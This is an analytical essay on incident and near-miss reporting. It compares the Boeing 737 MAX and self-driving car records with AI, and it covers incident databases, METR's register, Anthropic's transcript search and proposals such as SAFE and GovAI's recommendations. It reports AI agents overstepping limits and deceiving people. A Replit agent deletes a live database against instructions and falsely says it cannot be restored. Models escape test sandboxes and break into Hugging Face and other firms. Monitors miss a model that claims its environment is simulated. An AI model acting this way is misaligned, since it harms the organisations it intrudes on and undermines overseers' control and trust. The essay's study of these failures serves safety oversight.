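An analyst must name the catastrophe before judging whether an incident was on a path to it. The overfilled tower at Texas City was on a path to an explosion, whereas a fall on the stairs was not. Analysts can recognise only the paths that someone has thought of, which is also a limit of nuclear plant models. AI developers have no agreed set of paths, so they should record incidents that don't seem to be on any path and review them later.

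Design kept an incident from becoming an accident if a barrier worked as its builders intended and would probably work again. Any other escape was luck, such as favourable sunlight or an empty stretch of track.

The test gives different results for different AI incidents. In 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. This was not a step toward the loss of human control over an AI system, and more such briefs would not bring that catastrophe closer. The brief could have led to an unjust ruling. The lawyers had failed to check their sources, but their opponents looked for the decisions and could not find them, which is how an adversarial court is designed to work. The same failure would be more alarming in a military headquarters, where a false report could start a war and there would be no opposing lawyer to check it.

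In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. This event is closer to a loss of control, because the agent took a destructive action against instructions. A catastrophe would also have required access to something far more dangerous than business records. The instruction did not stop the agent, and no technical barrier separated its work from the live data. A recovery system was in place by design, but the agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He recovered it only because he did not believe the agent and tried anyway.

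The breaches of 2026 showed that an agent can leave its test environment. An agent that does so has already broken through one barrier on the path to a loss of control. How worrying the event is depends largely on what stopped the agent, which an incident log entry of "no damage" would not show. If a second barrier blocked its connection to the internet and alerted staff, who shut the agent down, the developer has a fault to repair but also some evidence that its defences work. If the agent reached the internet and stopped only because it had finished its task, nothing the developer built prevented worse harm.

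## Minor incidents and company claims: the Boeing 737 MAX and self-driving cars

Boeing and self-driving car developers made specific public safety claims that outsiders can now compare with records from the time. Most of Boeing's records were private until after two crashes. Self-driving cars have produced far more public data, but for years the data were hard to interpret.

The 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner, entered service in May 2017. Its design made the nose tend to pitch up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading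 triggered MCAS repeatedly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

### What Boeing knew before the first crash

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without expensive simulator training. Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022), a law firm's account of a later case against the company, explains how MCAS was left out of the manuals. Two Boeing employees told the FAA that it would activate only at high speeds, in conditions that airline pilots were unlikely to encounter. On that basis, the FAA provisionally agreed to the omission. Boeing then extended MCAS to ordinary flying speeds, and the two employees did not tell the FAA. One of them admitted in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

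Boeing relied mainly on pilots to counter an MCAS failure, and it had evidence that they might respond too slowly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in late 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to the problem in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but could find no record of having told the FAA.

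Other warnings were less clear at the time. In June 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and an engineer wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. The next day another employee asked whether repeated MCAS activations were a safety problem. A colleague thought they were not, except that a pilot fighting the system could gradually end up with the tail badly out of position. The Lion Air pilots fought it more than 20 times. These exchanges look more damning after the crash than they would have in 2016, but Boeing could have checked the engineer's claim.

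By August 2017 Boeing also knew that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and kept delivering the aircraft without telling airlines or the FAA. Hindsight is not a problem here, because Boeing knew at the time that a feature it was supposed to provide was missing.

None of this was public. The clean accident record was, but it showed little. Even after a million flights without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate would have been about three per million flights. That is 30 times the rate for the previous 737 model, which ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* puts at one fatal crash per 10 million flights.

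The best warning in flight came on the same aircraft, a day before the first crash. According to a chronology published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the plane had had intermittent flight-control problems since 9 October. On 28 October MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down, but the crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and flew on to Jakarta using manual controls. According to the NTSB, the captain then told an engineer about three cockpit warnings. Indonesia's investigators found that he had not reported the most important facts, including that the crew had switched off the motor. As before the Dulles crash of 1974, the next crew did not learn what had happened.

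### What pilots reported to NASA

After the second crash, journalists searched the public database of ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system, for earlier warnings about the MAX. Koenig and Sisak, in *Pilots reported issues with new 737s, but are they relevant?*, found two reports from 2018 of the nose suddenly dropping. In both cases the pilots had just turned the autopilot on, and MCAS works only when the autopilot is off, so although these events look like warnings of the crashes, they probably had another cause.

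According to Quartz's *The FAA sees no problems in how it okayed Boeing's 737 Max*, the acting head of the FAA told senators that none of 24 ASRS reports about the MAX related to MCAS. That was true only of events in flight. One pilot had complained that Boeing had not explained changes to the aircraft's automation, and called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The complaint contradicted the idea that pilots had the information they needed, though it was not evidence that MCAS would fail.

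The database was also poorly suited to finding such a problem. NASA (2019) told the FAA in an email that it had no separate code for the MAX, so staff had searched the text of the reports for the aircraft's name. Before the first crash, a pilot who experienced an unexplained dive could hardly have blamed a system that the manual did not mention.

Airlines and pilots exposed that omission within two weeks of the Lion Air crash. Boeing's first bulletin, on 6 November 2018, reminded pilots how to handle unwanted movement of the tail but did not mention MCAS, and neither did the FAA's emergency directive the next day. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many requests from them. Three days later, Insurance Journal's *U.S. Pilots Maintain Boeing Never Warned of System Linked to 737 Crash* (2018) reported union leaders' complaints that no MAX documentation had explained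 it.

### The forecast of 15 crashes

On 3 December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would have 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over its lifetime if Boeing never fixed the MCAS software, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA must issue a safety directive when such an estimate exceeds 0.02 crashes. The agency had already issued one four weeks earlier, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

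This decision looks indefensible beside a forecast of 15 crashes, but the forecast covered about 30 years and an eventual 4,800 aircraft. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, when the fleet would still be small. Spreading the risk evenly gives a rough idea of the danger over those seven months, assuming an average of 400 aircraft in service:

15.4 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.0001 crashes per aircraft per year

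0.000107 × 400 × 7/12 ≈ 0.025 crashes before the fix

The FAA's assumptions therefore implied only about a 1 in 40 chance of another crash before the fix, but the next crash came after 14 weeks.

A wrong assumption is a more likely explanation than bad luck. The analysis assumed that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. If 1 in 10 failed, the expected number of crashes before July would be 0.25, and if half failed it would be about 1.2. By December, two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. Neither had seen the new directive, so a failure rate of one half would have been too pessimistic for crews who had. Still, 1 in 100 was a very confident guess, and evidence from Boeing's simulator test might have changed it.

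Congress later asked the National Academies to review the FAA's method. The reviewers recommended better data on how crews react and cited the nuclear regulator's probabilistic analysis as a model. They also found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. The agency refused to discuss the December 2018 analysis with them.

### What Boeing said between the crashes

On 27 November 2018 Boeing issued a press release assuring passengers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". That month its Safety Review Board had concluded that repeated MCAS activation was an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing, and its engineers had decided to redesign the software. Early drafts of the release mentioned the redesign, but Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, suggested removing the mention.

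On the same day, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union and told them about the planned changes, which the officials thought would take "maybe six weeks-ish". Boeing had removed this information from its public statement. It delivered nearly 150 more aircraft before the second crash. In January 2019, Boeing wrote to the FAA that the differences MCAS made did not affect flight safety.

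| Record | What it contained | Who had it before the second crash | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's simulator test, 2012 | Test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond | Boeing | October 2019 |
| ASRS reports, 2018 | No known MCAS event, but a complaint about the manual | NASA | March 2019, through the press |
| Boeing's safety review, November 2018 | MCAS was a safety issue that needed fixing | Boeing | After the second crash |
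| FAA's risk analysis, December 2018 | 15.4 crashes without a fix | FAA | December 2019 |

Boeing's claim that the MAX was as safe as any airliner ever built was unjustified even on the information it had that day, because its own board had just found a defect that needed fixing. Boeing's best defence is that the regulator agreed with it. The company told FlightGlobal that its own risk analysis was consistent with the FAA's, and that both had considered the interim instructions to pilots sufficient. This might justify letting the aircraft fly for a few months, but it does not justify the claim about the aircraft's safety.

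In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and Muilenburg $1 million, to settle charges by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, that they had negligently misled investors. Neither admitted or denied the SEC's findings (SEC, 2022). The evidence came from emails, drafts and internal reviews, and investigators obtained most of it only after 346 people had died.

### Why disengagements were a poor measure

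Developers of self-driving cars had to prove their cars were safe before many were on the road. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, estimates that showing a human-level death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing a human-level injury rate would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Developers can therefore get evidence much sooner from less serious events, provided that companies count them in the same way.

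California tried to record such events by requiring companies to report disengagements, in which a test car's self-driving system was switched off because it had failed or because the human driver had to take over for safety. Google's first report, covering late 2014 to late 2015, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. The system detected a failure in 272 of them, and the driver took over in the other 69. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them if the driver had not taken over. The same driving therefore produced 341, 69 or 13 warnings, depending on which events count. Google also left out thousands of routine handovers, as the rules allowed.

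Each company had to judge for itself whether safety had required a takeover. Companies also tested on different roads, and one testing on difficult city streets could easily look worse than one testing in a quiet suburb. The Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement about every 200 miles in 2018 and one every 18,050 miles in 2019. The 2019 figure put it ahead of Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, but was based on only six disengagements.

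Publishing a ranking also gave companies a reason to discourage drivers from taking over, even though taking over early is often the safest choice. Kyle Vogt, then a senior executive at the self-driving company Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that disengagement figures were a poor guide to whether a car was ready for public use. Vogt had a commercial interest, but his argument was sound, because a disengagement resembles a near miss whose severity nobody has measured.

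### Federal crash reports without miles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars. The order also covered driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but require a human to watch the road. A crash counted if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies had to report crashes even when their software had handed over control at the last moment.

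The order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, of which Tesla had reported 273. Tesla had many cars using its system and received crash data from them automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained, so Tesla's higher count does not show that its system was the most dangerous.

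NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, or a minor self-driving car crash that caused less than $1,000 of damage. A fall in reports after that date could therefore reflect the new rules alone.

### How Cruise lost its permit

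In April 2023 Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, announced that its cars had driven a million miles without a human driver and had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in similar conditions. A million miles was far too few to measure the cars' rate of fatal crashes. But the claim that eventually failed was that regulators could trust Cruise to tell them when something went wrong.

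On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The Cruise car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company met regulators. They played a video of the crash and relied on it to show the dragging, which nobody described aloud, but connection problems interrupted the video at some meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, which Cruise disputed. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers.

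Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Cruise still paid California's utilities regulator $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

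One crash barely changed Cruise's collision rate, and a human driver had caused the first impact. The dragging of the pedestrian revealed a technical fault, which Cruise fixed with a software recall. Cruise's incomplete account of the crash did more lasting damage, because every other safety figure from the company depended on its willingness to report bad news.

### What Waymo's and Tesla's crash counts show

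Waymo's cars have driven enough miles for researchers to compare their crash rates directly with those of human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) examined 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars with human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%, so the cars were fairly clearly safer on this measure, though by an uncertain amount.

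The main objections concern the comparison with human drivers. Many minor human crashes are never reported to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is easier to beat than the record of a careful driver in a new car. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed the second objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims, compared with 26 expected from human drivers, and the advantage remained large against drivers of recent models. Waymo employees helped write both studies, but the company publishes its crash data and mileage for others to check.

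Even Waymo's record includes too few fatal crashes for a useful comparison with human drivers. By September 2025 the company had published data on 127 million miles, less than half of RAND's 275 million. At the human rate that RAND used, that distance would lead to only about 1.4 deaths. Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, and in both another vehicle had run into the Waymo.

Tesla's best-known figures are weaker evidence, although they cover far more driving. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with its driver-assistance system Autopilot on, against a US average of one per 702,000 miles. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer for everyone, and a human is supposed to correct its mistakes. In an earlier comparison, Tesla's cars with Autopilot appeared to crash 43% less often than those with simpler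 assistance. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted for the amount of motorway driving, the difference shrank to 10%.

Tesla also mainly counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint. NHTSA found in 2024 that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police, so comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes overstates its cars' safety. The company's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee aboard, had at least seven reported crashes in roughly their first 250,000 miles. Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders could not tell a scraped bumper in a car park from a serious software error.

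Crash rates can also miss a specific danger. By November 2025, Austin's school district had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing a stopped school bus. None had hit a child, so these events added nothing to Waymo's injury rate, but each removed a safeguard for children crossing the road. Five happened after Waymo told the district it had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a formal recall in December.

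## Who records AI near misses

Outsiders can check Waymo's safety claims because the company publishes its crashes and mileage. Nothing similar exists for near misses involving general-purpose AI. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, but they found no widely adopted system for doing this in AI. Instead, volunteers, developers and researchers keep several partial records, each with its own sources and rules.

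### Databases built from public reports

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping to give AI developers a shared record of past failures like aviation's. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. Several reports of the same event go into one entry, so a failure with heavy press coverage still counts only once.

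The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to include alleged harm and "near harm" in which an AI system played an important part. Its definition of near harm is narrower than the usual meaning of a near miss, because something outside the system must have prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. It usually isn't near harm if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked.

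This rule makes sense for a catalogue of harm, but it leaves out many cases in which barriers held. Safety analysts need those cases to estimate how often barriers work. By default, the guide also excludes model errors that are confined to testing and have no further consequences. An AI agent that tried to leave its evaluation environment and failed would therefore probably get no entry.

TIME reports that the number of incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024, though part of the increase reflects growing media attention. Wei and Heim note that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society rather than the industry, and that databases like it often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

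The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to find and classify news stories. In November 2026, it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The software applies the phrase "could plausibly lead to" harm loosely, so the hazards include Norway's restrictions on new data centres, Microsoft's lobbying over Chinese components and a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. A count of near misses that included every hazard would therefore include forecasts and policy disputes.

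The OECD says AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That fall is not evidence that AI has become safer, because the volume of news is a poor measure of exposure. A month with many product launches would lower the share even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

Members of the public may notice failures that never reach the press, but they have had no simple way to report them to everyone concerned. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, which is meant to send a single report to every organisation that needs it. At its launch in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Even a complete version would help little with near misses in a developer's own tests, which the public cannot see.

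### What developers publish about themselves

The main public sources for those internal near misses are the developers' own publications. When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests it went through and the problems staff found. Companies also publish separate posts about individual incidents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both did so in July 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

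The developer decides which events to include in a system card and how much to say about them. The number of troubling episodes in a card therefore depends on how hard the company looked and how much it chose to report, as well as on how the model behaved.

Anthropic has said it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If the company publishes and follows such criteria, readers will be better able to judge whether a lack of reports means it found nothing that met them.

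System cards can describe precursors of more serious events. Anthropic had described milder forms of the behaviour behind its 2026 breaches in earlier cards, but its pre-release checks did not show that its models could misbehave so severely.

### METR's register of agent incidents

METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected many of these episodes in one place. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR compiled them for a report on the risks from advanced AI in February and March 2026, and left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The entries came from these sources:

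| Source | Entries |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview | 13 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

Of the 24 entries from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic, seven times as many as from OpenAI. The difference may only be that Anthropic publishes more, so the register is not a reliable way to rank companies by how often their agents misbehave. A company that published nothing would have no entries from this source.

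The 18 entries from METR's own tests are also an incomplete count. METR found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating and, after a quick review, selected the incidents that seemed most interesting.

METR (2026) grades each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment. Deception covers steps to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher tiers include getting around routine security or monitoring, and the highest involves resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down.

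Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. It rates overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably. An Anthropic model therefore helps grade incidents that mostly involve Anthropic models, including some of its own. This could bias the scores, although METR publishes the grading instructions and every incident's result so that others can check them.

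METR's tiers resemble nuclear scoring more than the press databases do, because they are based on the barriers an agent could defeat rather than the harm it did. But the tiers aren't probabilities, so nobody can add them up to get an expected number of catastrophes, as nuclear analysts do with core damage scores.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if companies had applied it.

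That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because the register includes only incidents that people noticed. If an agent had erased the evidence of its actions, METR would probably have had nothing to record. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or chosen not to report them.

### Searching the logs afterwards

Developers can also search transcripts, the stored records of what a model wrote and did, for incidents they missed. Like the flight data that airlines download, transcripts cover uneventful activity as well as failures, so developers know how much model activity a search covers. None of the other records provides this information.

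On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, across six runs, in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

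Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. However, four of the six were repetitions of the same test, and the model attacked the same company in all four, so they are far from independent. The right denominator also depends on the safety claim. An analyst assessing containment should count all the runs that staff believed were sealed off, but one studying what a model does when it discovers an open connection should count only the runs that had one.

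Anthropic had used AI agents to do the first search quickly, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

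Finding all four again is some evidence that the search worked, but four is a small number. Suppose that the search had a detection rate of only 47% and that its chance of finding each incident was independent. It would still have found all four about 5% of the time:

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore can't rule out that the search misses about half of such incidents. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

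A search can also miss incidents because the company failed to keep the relevant logs or forgot to include them, as happened in July. A scan for internet access would miss an agent that sabotaged its developer's code without going online.

A reviewer with the right transcript may still misread it. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the incident that worried the company most, in which a model published a malicious software package, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated.

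Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour departs from its developer's intentions. Its staff later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence to see whether the models would act differently. They concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

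The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that almost no developer other than Anthropic could have conducted a search on this scale, and that a duty to report an incident begins only when a company knows about it. A developer that never searches its logs will therefore have fewer incidents to report than one that searches them.

### Proposals for a shared system

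In 2023, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that catalogues of media reports do not prevent incidents. Shrishak called for a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses, modelled on aviation's, with incentives for developers and the organisations that use their systems.

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pesticides, and are less sure that the aviation model would work for AI. US railways tried to copy it with a programme that NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies may be equally reluctant, since they compete intensely and rarely share technical details. Some of aviation's other reporting programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI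 industry.

Their comparison also shows that some reporting systems help people learn from mistakes, while others hold companies responsible for harm. Few do both, because the threat of a fine discourages the candid reports that people learn most from. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments with both aims may need separate systems.

A more detailed plan appeared on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its breach. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The people who drafted it work for members of an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Hugging Face and Cisco.

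Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists incidents that members would have to report, including unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses. Members would also have to report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. They would preserve the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate", and report on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers.

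Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would have to report a break-in even if its model had treated the target as part of a simulation. This rule is sensible because it can take a long time to work out why a model did something, as Anthropic found.

The Linux Foundation presents NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example to follow. Justin Boitano of Nvidia extended the comparison by likening a flight recorder to the software that runs an agent and monitors everything it does. But ASRS collects people's accounts of what went wrong, not data from flight recorders.

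SAFE also lacks two of the features that make pilots willing to report to NASA. One is the waiver of penalties. SAFE would give companies no formal legal protection, according to Axios. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but companies that support the proposal may still hesitate to send in a damaging report.

A neutral public body is also missing. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, points out that governments would take part in SAFE only as observers. Accascina suggests keeping reports confidential but normally making their lessons public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors but would not have the final say on whether publication was safe.

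The most recent of these plans would change the law. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara published on 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and a developer's internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
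4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect those who report from some legal consequences.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations address a reporting gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. The breach happened during an internal test, and a California official told state lawmakers that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting to the state, according to Mission Local.

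GovAI's fourth recommendation would help victims identify the AI agent behind an incident. An organisation that finds an intruder in its systems may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, let alone whose it was. If it knew, it could report the incident even when the developer had noticed nothing.

### Candour and exposure

These proposals differ most over whether the public should learn which company failed. A company that writes an honest account of its failure creates evidence that others could use to sue it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives this as the main reason companies have not shared their incidents as the database's founders hoped. The risk of being sued has grown recently. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

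Evidence from medicine supports McGregor's explanation. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. They also warn that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. That would leave fewer logs to search as well as fewer reports.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, likewise argues that information sharing depends on trust. It wants to keep the sharing of safety information separate from formal incident reporting, because it expects companies that fear exposure to contribute less. Its members have an interest in confidentiality, but the railway programme failed to attract companies, which suggests that reluctance to share is a real problem.

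McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but it could also leave outsiders with less evidence about whether a company knew of a danger and ignored it.

The best argument for naming companies is that people can then check a company's assurances against its history. They can do this for a nuclear plant such as Davis-Besse using the public record of precursors, but they can't do it for an airline using the ASRS database. Compulsory reporting to an authority may also improve companies' conduct. Wei and Heim cite research on state laws that require companies to report data breaches to attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because the laws deterred careless practices.

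Immunity is also harder to defend for a large company than for a pilot. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept it after the breaches of 2026. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place without a pilot's report, whereas the public learned of the AI breaches only when the developers chose to disclose them. A victim may notice an intruder, as Hugging Face did, but the two organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed theirs.

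Even when reporting is compulsory, companies can avoid it by interpreting the rules narrowly. Some data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Under a similar law for AI, a company might argue that an agent's escape was part of a test, or that the agent could never have done serious harm.

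De-identification works well for pilots but may not work for AI developers. NASA receives so many reports that one pilot's story is hard to trace, whereas only a few companies build the most capable models. A report detailed enough to be useful could easily reveal which company it came from, and removing the revealing details might leave very little for the other companies to learn.

A hybrid system could avoid part of this conflict by treating individuals differently from companies and minor events differently from serious ones. Aviation has such a system, in which NASA handles pilots' confidential reports and the NTSB publicly investigates accidents. In AI, employees could report near misses in confidence to a body with no power to punish anyone, while independent investigators would examine serious events and name the companies involved.

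Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) made an early case for combining different kinds of reporting. GovAI's recommendations are similar in that they include both safe harbours and compulsory independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and says they need broad access, including permission to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

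Someone would have to decide which events are serious enough for a public investigation. In aviation this is usually easy, because investigators deal mainly with accidents. The most important AI events so far may be near misses that did little harm, so whoever decides would have to judge what could have happened. If companies made that judgement, they could keep their most embarrassing failures in the confidential system. An outside body should therefore make it, using criteria it sets before the event.

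The protection would also need limits. The FAA can still use a radar recording of a flight that a pilot has reported, and investigators of an AI incident should likewise be able to use the underlying logs even if the report is protected. Companies could then report candidly but could not hide an event by reporting it first.

Until the law requires independent investigations, developers can set the terms. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. OpenAI's terms were more restrictive. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and the research group Redwood Research to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effectively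 OpenAI had investigated the breach and fixed the problems behind it. Investigators working under those terms can explain what the agents did, but not whether the company responded properly to earlier warnings.

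## The warnings before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

OpenAI kept most of the earlier warnings out of METR's investigation but described them in its own technical report on 26 August 2026. The report lists what OpenAI's agents did from April to July and, in less detail, what its staff noticed. This is enough information to examine the case as a nuclear analyst would, by asking at each step which barriers had failed and which remained.

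OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The models escaped through flaws in a shared software service, then entered Hugging Face's systems using credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's platform. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

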